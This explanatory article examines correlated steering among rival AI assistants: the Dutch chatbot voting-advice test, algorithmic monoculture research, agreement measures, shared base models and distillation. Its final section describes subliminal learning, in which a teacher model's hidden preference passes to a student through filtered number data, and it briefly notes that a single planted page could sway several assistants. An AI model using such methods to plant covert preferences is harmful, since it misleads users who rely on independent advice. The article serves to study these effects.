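# Correlated steering across AI assistants that share models, data and advertising suppliers

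## What correlated steering is

Correlated steering occurs when AI assistants from competing companies push their users towards the same options more often than one would expect if each had reached its advice independently. It matters because people check one assistant's answers against another's. Someone who doubts ChatGPT's answer can ask Gemini, but the second answer adds little if the same influence skewed both. Many assistants draw on the same training data, search results or advertising systems, so they can lean the same way without any agreement between the companies. It is hard to work out the cause from the answers alone, as a Dutch test of voting advice illustrates.

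### The Dutch voting-advice test

About a week before the Dutch parliamentary election of 29 October 2025, the country's data protection authority published a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Le Chat. It gave the chatbots invented voter profiles and asked which parties suited each one. Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025) reports that there were 1,500 profiles and that the chatbots named the three best matches for each. *Fact check* (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025), a Euronews report, describes 200 typical profiles for every party then in parliament. The two counts are hard to reconcile, since 15 parties had won seats at the previous election, which would make 3,000 profiles.

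For comparison, the authority used Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established online voting aids. A voter answers about 30 policy questions, and the aid calculates which parties' positions are closest to the voter's. The matching doesn't use a language model, and its method is public.

The main result, from the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025), is that the four chatbots ranked one of the same two parties first in over 56% of cases. The two were the PVV, Geert Wilders's hard-right Party for Freedom, and GroenLinks-PvdA, an alliance of greens and Labour. For one chatbot, the share was over 80%. DutchNews.nl's *Chatbots make "unreliable" voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) puts the shares at roughly 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. D66, SP, VVD and PvdD came first much less often. The farmers' party BBB, the Christian Democrats of the CDA, the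 orthodox Protestant SGP, and DENK almost never came first, even when a profile exactly matched the views of one of them.

The chatbots tended to match left-leaning profiles with GroenLinks-PvdA and right-leaning ones with the PVV, so their answers reflected which side a voter was on but missed most of the finer distinctions.

Al Jazeera describes this as a pull towards the fringes of the political spectrum, but Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien point out that these were the two parties forecasters expected to win the most seats. Size seems to be the better description, because the SP and the SGP are hardly centrist and neither did well in the chatbots' recommendations. But size does not explain every result. The chatbots also recommended JA21 surprisingly often, although it is a young right-wing party with comparatively little media coverage.

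The authority ran a second round of tests before the municipal elections of March 2026. According to the company blog Beeble, it tested five assistants, adding Anthropic's Claude, and under 1% of their recommendations named a specific local party. Such parties often take a significant share of the municipal vote, so leaving them out can also steer voters. The blog is a weak source for the figure, but an NL Times headline on the day of publication also reports that chatbots ignore local parties.

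In a University of Amsterdam survey (2025), 17.2% of respondents aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

### What goes into an assistant's answer

An assistant, as the word is used here, is an AI product that answers people's questions or acts for them. The company that sells it is the vendor. ChatGPT is an assistant and OpenAI is its vendor. An upstream supplier is any firm or source that provides an input to the assistant, and a vendor can be its own supplier for some inputs while buying or collecting others. The inputs enter in roughly this order:

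1. The base model is a large network that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict what comes next, and it holds most of what the assistant "knows" about, say, Dutch parties.
2. In further training, the vendor uses examples and ratings to turn that model into something that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests.
3. Search results are web pages that the assistant fetches when a question arrives, often through a search engine that another company runs.
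4. Personal data covers what the user has told the assistant before, and may include records from data brokers, firms that collect such information from many sources and sell it.
5. Paid placements are advertisements in or beside the answer, which advertisers may buy through a marketplace that serves more than one assistant.

A Dutch case illustrates the first item. In February 2026, local media reported that AI-built voting aids for the municipal elections were misleading voters, in some cases by recommending parties that were not standing. In the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Bikker (ChristenUnie) aan de Minister van Binnenlandse Zaken* (2026), the interior minister replied that one of these aids, keus.nl, was built on Claude. Its maker, the vendor in this case, has since taken it offline. Anthropic was the upstream supplier, so a voter who compared keus.nl with Claude itself would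 have been consulting much the same model twice.

Brand names are therefore a poor way to count independent opinions. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a Danish test of political bias in models that included ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen. Those six names come from five companies, because Google makes both Gemini and Gemma.

The first three inputs are the plausible explanations for the results of the Dutch test of October 2025. The voters were fictitious, so data brokers had no real history of them to sell, and no account of the test mentions advertising. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens pointed to training data that outsiders cannot verify and to information from the internet that may be wrong or out of date.

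### Steering and good advice

Steering means systematically pushing users towards some options over others in a way that their own needs do not explain. It can be unintentional. Lopsided recommendations are not in themselves a sign of anything wrong, because they may reflect what users need. If nine in ten people who ask for a cheap, reliable bicycle lock get the same recommendation, that lock may just be the best cheap one. Likewise, a chatbot that recommends the PVV to a voter who shares the party's positions has done what the voter asked.

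The Dutch test fixed the voters' needs in advance, so it measured more than the parties' popularity. If the profiles were spread evenly over 15 parties, as Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien describe, a matcher that always found the right party would put the PVV or GroenLinks-PvdA first for 2 profiles in every 15, or about 13%. The chatbots did so more than four times as often.

That comparison probably overstates the steering, because neighbouring parties share many positions and a profile typical of one can fit another about as well. Comparing the chatbots' answers with the voting aids' rankings for the same profiles would be fairer, though even those rankings depend on which policy questions the aids' makers chose to include. The exact matches are stronger evidence, because similarity between parties does little to explain why the CDA doesn't come first for a profile that reproduces its views.

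Steering is *correlated* when assistants from several vendors steer in the same direction more often than a stated baseline predicts. The baseline is how much agreement to expect if the assistants were independent, given the factors the analyst chooses to allow for. The 13% above is a crude baseline because it allows only for the voters' views. An analyst who thought any sensible adviser would lean somewhat towards large parties would set a higher baseline and find less excess agreement to explain.

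The pooled figure of 56% also does not establish that all four chatbots leaned the same way to a similar degree. If each handled the same number of profiles, the one above 80% raised the average, and the other three averaged about 48%. That is still far above 13%, but one of those three could have matched voters tolerably well. A pooled share also does not show whether the *same* voter would have received the same poor match from every chatbot, which is what matters to someone looking for a second opinion. The authority said the chatbots remarkably often arrived at the same two parties, so correlated steering is the natural reading, but measuring it properly would require each chatbot's results for each profile.

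### Four explanations for agreement

If the pattern is real and common to several vendors, it could have arisen in at least four ways, and these call for different remedies.

The assistants may be responding to the same facts. Even if every vendor had built its product independently, all four chatbots would have faced the same election, in which two parties led the forecasts and a voter with left-wing views was closer to GroenLinks-PvdA than to the PVV. Some of their agreement is therefore correct. This doesn't explain the mismatched CDA voter, where the most likely explanation is a party's prominence rather than its fit with the voter. Joost van der Burgt, the authority's project manager, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that chatbots are essentially statistical machines for predicting words, and that a party on the voter's side of the spectrum can look like "a safe choice". On this account,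 the assistants make the same mistake for the same reason, with no connection between them beyond the world they describe. JA21 doesn't fit this account well, because a young party with little coverage is not an obvious safe choice.

Correlated steering can also arise when assistants share a supplier. OpenAI, Google, xAI and Mistral each train their own base models, so shared text is a more obvious explanation for the Dutch case than a shared base model. If all four models had learned about Dutch politics from the same news archives, and those archives gave Wilders many times the space they gave the leader of the SGP, all four would have absorbed the same distorted picture. A search engine that returned the same few pages to several chatbots would have a similar effect. The dependence of many decision-makers on one algorithm, or on algorithms with common components, is called algorithmic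 monoculture. It also means that outsiders could influence several assistants by planting a single page that they all read. In answers to the Tweede Kamer, the minister mentioned a warning from a parliamentary round table that people can use disinformation to influence language models.

This explanation overlaps with the previous one, because an assistant has access only to text about the facts. The distinction still matters in practice, because agreement that comes from a skewed source should weaken when the source changes, while agreement that comes from the parties' actual positions should persist. The developers of Wahl.Chat, a German election chatbot, made roughly this kind of change when they had it rely on party manifestos instead of general web content, although they were trying to build a better voting aid, not to test the causes of bias.

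A third possibility is that the vendors separately optimised their assistants towards the same goal. Companies that want satisfied users will reward similar behaviour in training, so their assistants can behave alike even if the companies share no supplier and never communicate. For example, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all train their assistants to avoid political questions that could expose biases. When a voter in Los Angeles sent Claude a photograph of a ballot and asked whom to vote for, it at first declined. In the Dutch test, the common goal would have to be something like giving a direct, plausible answer when asked for one. A well-known party sounds like a more plausible answer than an obscure one, so companies that each reward plausibility could end up with assistants that favour the same parties.

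Regulators can also give providers a common goal. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens called on all chatbot providers to stop people from using their systems for voting advice, and the minister then opened talks with the companies. If the chatbots all refuse such questions at the next election, their responses will agree almost completely, for a reason that is public.

Finally, the vendors or their systems may coordinate. The vendors could agree on what to recommend, or rivals could coordinate tacitly, adapting to each other's behaviour until they act alike without any agreement or messages. In the Dutch case, four competing companies or their products would have had to settle on promoting two bitterly opposed parties, and it is hard to see what any of them would gain. The motive would be much easier to find if the assistants were recommending hotels or insurance policies and the vendors earned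 a commission on each sale, yet the pattern in the answers could look the same.

The authority did not think the bias was deliberate and regarded the shortcomings as a consequence of how chatbots operate, according to TRT World's *AI chatbots ‘unreliable and biased’ in election guidance, says Dutch watchdog*. That judgement is reasonable, and the lack of a motive supports it, but it rests on how such systems generally behave. The comparison with the voting aids could not have established this. The test recorded which parties came out on top for which profiles. It did not vary the training data, switch off web search or examine how the vendors had trained their models, and van der Burgt said that neither the authority nor the public nor journalists could work out why a chatbot gives a particular answer. Even if coordination is set aside as far-fetched, "the way chatbots operate" is equally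 consistent with the other three explanations. A vendor trying to fix the problem would not know from this test whether to look for better sources on small parties or to change what its training rewards.

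## What research on shared algorithms predicts, and how sameness is measured

The Dutch test could not show whether common sources, common facts or common goals made the chatbots agree. Researchers have looked more closely at common sources in hiring, where many employers buy screening software from the same few suppliers. Their work predicts when common sources cause harm and to whom, and includes most of the measures an auditor needs to compare assistants.

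### How a better ranking can leave two firms worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, analysed two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. The model runs as follows:

1. Each candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms and which neither can see.
2. Each firm chooses a source for its ranking of the candidates. It can use its own evaluator or an algorithm that one supplier offers to both. Every ranking contains random errors, though the algorithm makes fewer. The firms' own evaluators err independently, whereas two firms that choose the algorithm get the identical list, mistakes included.
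3. Chance decides which firm hires first. That firm takes the top name on its list, and its rival then takes the highest name on its own list that is still available.

In an invented example, firms hire from three candidates. Two are strong and worth 10 each to the firm that hires them, and one is weak and worth nothing. A firm's own evaluator ranks a strong candidate first 80% of the time, and the algorithm does so 90% of the time. Both strong candidates are equally likely to be ranked first, and the remaining two candidates follow in random order. The table gives the average value of a firm's hire when each firm is equally likely to choose first.

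| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 7.40 | 7.20 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 8.20 | 7.25 |

A firm hires better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both firms adopt it and average 7.25. They would have averaged 7.40 if both had kept their own evaluators.

The firm that hires last bears the loss. With the shared algorithm, the firm that goes first averages 9. Its rival has to take the runner-up on the same list. Once a strong candidate has gone, the runner-up is equally likely to be the other strong candidate or the weak one, and the rival averages 5.5. With separate evaluators, the firm that goes first averages only 8, but its rival averages 6.8, because the rival's own list may well have the other strong candidate on top. Combined, the two averages come to 14.5 with the shared algorithm and 14.8 with separate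 evaluators.

Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower. They prove that it can happen whenever two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list is better, on average, than the second on that list. Second, a firm hiring last does better if the rival ahead of it ranked the candidates less accurately. Under these conditions, however skilled the firms' own evaluators are, there is some more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose, even though both would do better if both used their own evaluators.

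Whether the conditions hold depends on how the errors are distributed. They always hold in the Mallows model, where a ranking becomes less likely the more pairs it puts in the wrong order. In the Plackett–Luce model, which fills the list one place at a time and favours better candidates at each step, sharing makes no difference. With 15 candidates and errors from a Laplace distribution, which produces more extreme values than a bell curve, a firm can do better with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

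The losses in the paper's worked examples are also small. One is about 4%, and in another, with three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 under the algorithm and 0.552 without it. The 2021 paper left open how large the losses could get. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026; this is Robert Kleinberg, not Jon) proves, for a broader version of the model, that the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what firms get when each chooses for itself. The proof requires that no candidate has a negative value and that rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If sources of advice can instead favour the worse candidate without limit, the loss has no upper bound.

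Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that it is less of a problem than its critics have supposed. They simulated a market of 1,000 candidates in which each firm had its own noisy estimate of every candidate. Firms that used their separate estimates hired better people than firms that shared one equally noisy estimate, but firms did best when they shared the average of all their estimates. The harm from monoculture in these models therefore comes from discarding information, and a shared system that pooled the information would avoid it. Hedden and Raghavan admit that building such a system may be impractical. They also point out that the case for separate evaluators assumes independent errors, which is implausible for both people and software.

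### Why applicants can gain

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) reports a result about the people being ranked that goes against most of the literature. Its model has many firms, a fixed number of jobs, and more applicants than jobs. Each firm makes an offer to every applicant whose estimated value is above a cutoff, and applicants accept the offer they like best.

If all firms use the same estimate, an applicant who clears the cutoff at one clears it at all and takes their first choice. If firms judge separately, the same applicant might get an offer only from their fourth choice. On average, applicants therefore like the firm that hires them more under monoculture.

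Monoculture also doesn't leave more people without a job. Separate judgements give each applicant several chances to impress someone, but the number of jobs is the same, so the cutoff rises until the number of offers matches the number of jobs.

Sharing one estimate changes who misses out. When many firms judge separately, almost every strong applicant impresses at least one of them, as long as very large errors are rare enough. With a shared estimate, a strong applicant who gets a bad score is rejected everywhere. Firms end up with weaker staff, and some strong applicants face a trade-off between a better chance of their favourite job and a better chance of any job. Extra applications also stop helping, since every firm uses the same score. Peng and Garg count this in favour of monoculture, because applicants from richer backgrounds tend to send more applications. Their results do not address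 the worry that a single biased algorithm could spread its bias across a whole market.

### What carries over to assistants that recommend products

When a firm hires someone, that person leaves the pool and other firms have to choose from who is left. The loss in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model largely disappears for goods made in quantity, because a bicycle lock that one assistant recommends stays on sale to everybody else. The loss remains for things that run out, such as hotel rooms, rented flats and a good plumber's time.

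The value of an independent list does carry over to assistants. A user who dislikes an assistant's top suggestion can take the runner-up or ask a rival assistant. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a hiring committee with a similar choice, which can fill a second post from yesterday's list or meet again and draw up a new one. Under their condition about disagreement at the top, the new list is the better choice on average. If both assistants took their rankings from the same supplier, the user would get the same list again.

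The reassurance from Peng and Garg is weaker for AI assistants because their model fixes the number of jobs, while the number of sellers that assistants mention can vary. Three assistants that each name three locks could mention nine sellers between them or only three. Sharing can therefore increase the number of sellers that no assistant mentions, although it cannot increase the number of unemployed applicants in their model. The assumption that every option has the same value for everyone also fits poorly, since a cyclist in Amsterdam and one in rural Wales need different locks.

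Hedden and Raghavan also argue that competition gives firms a reason to seek out their own information, since a firm profits by finding good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks. This argument applies less well to assistants. An employer eventually learns whether a new recruit is any good, but someone who bought the second-best lock may never learn that there was a better one, and so has no reason to switch to another assistant.

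The objection to monoculture they find most compelling is that it limits exploration, and this fits assistants closely. They simulated 1,000 people choosing in turn between two options of unknown quality. Each person picked the option with the better average result so far, much as an assistant does when someone asks for the best Mexican restaurant. If the better option does badly by chance early on, people stop choosing it and never learn of the mistake. This happened more often when everyone saw all the earlier results than when people belonged to separate groups and saw only their own group's results. By the same logic, every assistant that reads the same review site could stop recommending a good restaurant because of a few unlucky early reviews.

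### Counting the people whom every system fails

To measure how often separate systems fail the same person, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a ratio. The top of the fraction is the share of people whom every system fails. The bottom is the share one would expect if the systems failed people independently, which is the product of their failure rates:

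$$H = \frac{\text{observed share failed by all } k \text{ systems}}{f_1 \times f_2 \times \cdots \times f_k}$$

Suppose three assistants each omit 20% of the sellers who fit a request. If their omissions were independent, 0.8% of those sellers would be missing from all three (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). If 8% are missing from all three, the ratio of observed to expected overlap is 10. A ratio of 1 means there is no more overlap than expected under independence.

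Dividing by the failure rates keeps inaccurate systems from looking homogeneous merely because they fail a lot of people. But it also puts a ceiling on the ratio, because the share of people that every system fails can't exceed the failure rate of the best one. In this example the ceiling is 25 (20% divided by 0.8%). If each assistant omitted half the sellers, it would be 4. In a market of 1,000 sellers where each assistant names five and omits 99.5% of them, the ceiling is about 1.01, so the ratio would be close to 1 even if all three assistants gave identical answers.

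### Tests of the component-sharing hypothesis

Bommasani and colleagues used the ratio to test their component-sharing hypothesis, which is that sharing components such as training data or a base model increases the number of people whom every system fails.

Their tests of shared data used records such as German credit contracts and US census responses. For each dataset, they trained two or three models to predict different things, such as whether someone was employed and whether they had health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from a separate sample of the same population. Models with a common sample generally failed the same people more often. Error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so an audit of accuracy alone would have missed the difference. There were exceptions, and the results of the two conditions converged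 with larger samples.

The results for shared models were mixed. In one experiment, models had to detect whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. Some models started from CLIP, a large image model, and others were trained only on the celebrity photographs. The hypothesis predicts more shared failures among the models built on CLIP, but the models trained from scratch had the most. The researchers suspect that these models picked up quirks of the celebrity photographs, while CLIP's much broader training protected the others. If so, the experiment was partly another test of shared data.

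Among models that shared a base, homogeneity depended on how developers adapted it. Models that left the base unchanged and added only a simple classifier on top were the most homogeneous. Retraining the whole base reduced homogeneity. Experiments with the language model RoBERTa showed the same pattern, except that a method that leaves 99.92% of the base's parameters unchanged led to about as little homogeneity as retraining all of them. The number of parameters two systems share is therefore a poor predictor of how alike they will be. Two assistants built on the same base model might differ a good deal if their vendors trained them further in different ways.

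Both sets of experiments differ from the case of rival assistants. The models within each experiment did different jobs, whereas ChatGPT and Gemini answer the same questions. The data test also compared an identical sample with a fresh one from the same source, and those differ much less than, say, a French news archive and an American shopping site.

A follow-up paper, *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), analysed results for commercial systems from companies including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and IBM on 11 datasets. The tasks were recognising spoken commands, judging emotion in faces and judging whether a text is positive or negative, with three rival systems for each. On every dataset, all three systems failed on the same item more often than they would if their errors were independent.

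On one set of spoken digits, for instance, the systems' error rates were 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2%. If their errors were independent, all three would fail on 2.7% of recordings. They all failed on 12.9%, a ratio of almost 5. On a set of reviews called WAIMAI, the systems were more accurate and the ratio was about 22. The ratio was higher mostly because of the ceiling described above, not because the errors overlapped far more. In both cases, the items that every system got wrong made up 59% of the best system's errors.

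Improving one product did little to help the people whom every product failed. When a company's system improved, items that both rivals had also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10% of those it did fix. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system corrected 78 of these shared failures on the WAIMAI dataset and introduced 78 new ones.

Toups and colleagues could not tell whether shared components caused the overlap, because the companies disclose too little about how they build their systems. Some items may be harder than others, which would also produce overlap. Difficulty alone would explain it only if about a quarter of the items were roughly three and a half times as hard as the average, which the researchers consider extreme. Yet their test on 656 photographs of skin lesions suggests that difficulty matters. On the photographs that two dermatologists had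 both diagnosed correctly, two AI models failed together no more often than expected by chance. The dermatologists' results overlapped even more than the models' did, although the dermatologists shared no software.

### Whether training can remove shared errors

If sharing data makes systems fail the same people, a supplier might try training several different models on its data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) shows that whether this can succeed depends on where an error comes from.

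Some errors come from randomness in training, such as the starting values of the network. If most training runs on a dataset would get a case right, several runs are unlikely to all get it wrong. Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance of joint failure shrinks exponentially with the number of runs if the training method is accurate enough on the case and, with its random choices held fixed, gives much the same answer whichever sample it learns from. Methods this stable need a great deal of data, though, and training each model on its own data usually requires less data in total.

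Other errors come from gaps in the data. Retraining on the same data doesn't fix them; that takes more independent data. Suppose one seller in 1,000 is a repair shop that also sells parts, and a model can learn how to treat such shops only from examples. A random sample of 1,000 sellers has a 37% chance of containing none, and every model trained on that sample may then treat all such shops wrongly. The chance falls to 5% with 3,000 sellers and 0.7% with 5,000.

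Splitting a fixed amount of data between two models can help. Each model may be slightly less accurate than one trained on all the data, but their mistakes overlap less, so the chance that both fail can be lower than the chance that the single model fails.

A shared base model adds another source of joint failure. If half of all possible base models would lead an assistant to omit a certain seller 40% of the time, and the other half would never do so, an assistant omits the seller 20% of the time on average. Three assistants on separately chosen bases all omit the seller 0.8% of the time, as before. If they share a base, all three omit it 3.2% of the time (half of 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). This is four times as often, even though each vendor adapted the base independently and no assistant is less accurate than before.

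These are mathematical results about yes-or-no questions with a known correct answer. Cohen and colleagues leave rankings and generated text, which assistants mostly produce, to future work.

### Measures of agreement

The homogenization ratio works when each person's outcome can be classified as either a failure or not. Recommendations are often lists, and there is often no agreed right answer, so comparing assistants requires other measures.

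*Jaccard overlap* is the number of items two lists share divided by the number of distinct items across both. If two assistants each name five locks and have two in common, there are eight distinct locks and the overlap is 2/8, or 0.25. The score runs from 0 for no common items to 1 for identical sets, and it is lower than people tend to expect. Two lists of five that share three items score 0.43. The measure ignores order, so two assistants can score 1 and still rank different locks first.

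*Agreement on the top choice* is the share of questions for which two assistants put the same option first. This measure suits cases where people act on the first suggestion, or where an assistant buys something on its own.

Raw agreement is misleading when one option is popular, because assistants will often agree by chance. Suppose two assistants each recommend the same well-known lock to 70% of users and three other locks to 10% each, and that neither assistant's choice for a given user depends on the other's. They will agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 3 × (0.1 × 0.1) = 52% of the time. With four equally popular helmets, two independent assistants would agree 25% of the time. If an auditor finds 55% agreement on locks and 45% on helmets, the helmets are the greater worry, because agreement exceeds chance by 20 percentage points for helmets and only 3 for locks.

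*Agreement when both are wrong* is how often two assistants give the same wrong answer, counting only the questions both got wrong. It can be measured only where the right answer is known. It is useful because two good assistants will agree on right answers anyway, whereas wrong answers offer more ways to differ. The rate expected by chance depends on the number of options. On a test with four options per question, two assistants that choose wrong answers at random will match a third of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a random baseline of 12.7% for a dataset where most questions have ten options.

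The denominator also varies between papers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides by all the cases in which at least one model is wrong. If two assistants are both wrong on 20 questions, with the same wrong answer on 12 of them, and only one is wrong on another 20, they score 60% (12 of 20) on the usual measure and 30% (12 of 40) on this one.

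*Residual correlation* is the correlation that remains after removing the effect of known factors. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, estimate each model's chance of getting each question right, given the model's ability and the question's difficulty. They subtract that chance from the actual result (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), then check whether the differences for two models rise and fall together. A correlation near 0 means that the known factors account for the models' agreement, and a clearly positive one means that the models agree more than those factors predict.

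For example, two assistants that are each right 80% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 68% of questions if they are independent (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). But suppose half the questions are so easy that both always get them right, and each gets 60% of the rest. They would then match on 76% of questions, even with no connection between them. Once the analyst allows for difficulty, the extra 8 points disappear. The same method could work for products. The analyst would score each lock 1 if an assistant names it and 0 if it doesn't, and would allow for the lock's popularity, price and fit with the request.

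If a common supplier has made all the assistants favour one lock, and the analyst estimates that lock's popularity from their answers, subtracting popularity will also subtract the supplier's influence, which the audit is trying to detect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* estimates the pull of a wrong answer from models outside the pair being compared, which helps only if those models do not share that supplier. Sales figures avoid this problem at first, but they become less independent as more people buy what their assistants recommend.

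## Shared base models and training data

Rival assistants can share more than the public text they learned from. One vendor may build its product on another company's model, or train its own model on that model's answers, and customers seldom find out.

### Products built on another company's model

In a joint statement in January 2026, Apple and Google announced that the next Apple Foundation Models, which power Siri and Apple's other AI features, would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology" (Google, 2026).

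It is less clear how much of Gemini Apple's models contain. In June, Apple released details of five models and described them as custom-built in collaboration with Google. Apple specialised all five for different jobs from a common foundation, but its description leaves open whether that foundation was a version of Gemini. MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant* (2026) reports that Apple's AI vice-president, Amar Subramanya, told journalists that Apple had trained four of the models on proprietary data and then refined them with outputs from Gemini. He said the fifth and most capable model was similar in quality to Gemini.

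Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. MacRumors' *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google has given Apple complete access to Gemini. Apple can have Gemini perform tasks and write out its reasoning, then train a smaller model on both the answers and the reasoning.

At the June briefing, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, stressed that Apple uses none of the models Google offers its own customers and that Google Search is not the basis of Siri's knowledge. This means the two assistants have fewer suppliers in common, but Siri's model learned partly from Gemini, so comparing Siri's answer with Gemini's is not a fully independent check. The new Siri was also still changing in October 2026, when Apple was releasing it as a beta for older Apple TVs.

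Microsoft's Copilot, an older example, launched in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4, which also powered the paid version of ChatGPT. In 2025, Microsoft began to offer Anthropic's models in the workplace version. Because Copilot no longer uses models from a single supplier, an audit would need to record which model gave each answer.

Some coding assistants are built on Chinese models. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi is open-weight, so anyone can download the trained model and adapt it. *XAI and Cursor Strategy to Catch Up and Beat Anthropic in Coding* (2026), a reposted blog item and a weak source, reports that Composer 2.5 also started from a Kimi model and that Cursor is now training its own model from scratch with computing power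 from xAI.

Cursor's maker, Anysphere, has told two US House committees that it plans to explore phasing out Chinese models. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, and Faisal reports that the two companies are working together on the Grok models. If Cursor replaced Kimi with Grok, it could stop sharing a base model with rival products that use Kimi and start sharing one with those that use Grok.

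The committees' inquiry goes beyond coding. Two committee chairmen criticised Airbnb as well as Anysphere for building products on Chinese models (House Select Committee on China, *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere*, 2026). They later wrote to the delivery company DoorDash. They acknowledge that American companies may choose such models because the models are capable, cheap and easy to customise (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

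It is hard to trace which products share an open-weight model. A company can download one without signing a contract with its developer, so there may be no invoice or customer list that records the connection. Knowing that a product uses a Chinese model doesn't identify the supplier either, because DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and MiniMax all make open-weight models. Two American products that both use Chinese models may therefore use different ones.

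### How a preference gets into a model

Suppose that on the web pages a company collects for training, "the best bicycle lock is" is followed by brand A 60% of the time and by brand B the rest. A base model learns to predict the next word, so it will complete the phrase with A about 60% of the time. A rival that trains its model on the same pages will get similar odds without copying anything from the first company.

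Human ratings can magnify a lean like this. Vendors commonly pay people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict which answer people will prefer, and then adjust the assistant until its answers score well. The textbook version also penalises the assistant for straying too far from its starting point. If training fully succeeds, the odds of recommending A over B become:

$$\frac{P_{\text{new}}(A)}{P_{\text{new}}(B)} = \frac{P_{\text{old}}(A)}{P_{\text{old}}(B)} \times \left(\frac{w}{1-w}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

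Here *w* is the share of raters who prefer the answer with brand A, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. If 55% of raters prefer A, perhaps only because they have heard of it, and *β* is 0.1, the raters' odds of 55 to 45 are raised to the tenth power, which gives about 7.4. Multiplying the assistant's original odds of 60 to 40 by 7.4 gives roughly 11 to 1, so it now recommends A 92% of the time.

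Two vendors with entirely different raters could both end up with assistants that recommend A 92% of the time if the raters had the same mild preference. If the assistants choose independently, the chance that both recommend A for the same request rises from 36% to 84%.

Real training only approximates the formula, but researchers have observed models' answers becoming less varied. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) compares reviews by people with reviews by two older models. The human reviews contained 85,334 different words, while the models used about 34,000 and 21,000, even at the setting that gave the most varied output. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, by Elliot Kim and colleagues, notes that this narrowing was worse in models trained on human feedback. The word counts describe variety within a single model, though, and two models could narrow in different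 directions.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, is a third route to correlated steering. If Gemini's sample answers keep recommending brand A, a model trained on them will tend to recommend A as well. The vendor's obvious defence is to delete every example that mentions a brand.

### Preferences hidden in unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that deleting the examples may not be enough. A model can pick up another model's preference from data that appear to have nothing to do with it, an effect they named subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

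1. Researchers give a "teacher" model the instruction that it loves cats, then have it continue lists of random numbers.
2. They throw away any output that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
3. They train a "student", a fresh copy of the same base model, on the numbers that remain.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than it did before.

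Cloud and colleagues saw this in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and in a version of Alibaba's Qwen, but not between models whose weights, the numbers adjusted in training, started at different random values.

Their explanation, summarised in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026), is that the two models need to start from the same weights. A model uses the same weights for everything it does, so a change that makes "cat" more likely also slightly alters the numbers it produces. When a student with the same weights learns to imitate those numbers, its weights shift in a similar direction, and it picks up the preference for cats too. A model with different weights would change differently when learning to imitate the numbers.

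Tang and colleagues tested this with Pythia, a family of small research models. Some versions share starting weights but saw the training data in a different order, and others saw the data in the same order but have different starting weights. A run counted as a transfer if the student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any of the comparison students did, which were trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The final row of the table pairs Pythia models with models from a separate family, OLMo.

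| What teacher and student had in common | Runs with a transfer | Median increase in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither starting weights nor data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer can therefore happen without a shared base, but a shared base makes it far more common and far stronger. The 774 transfers between families are too many to explain by chance alone, which would rarely produce more than 229. However, the main Pythia models have only 160 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a commercial assistant.

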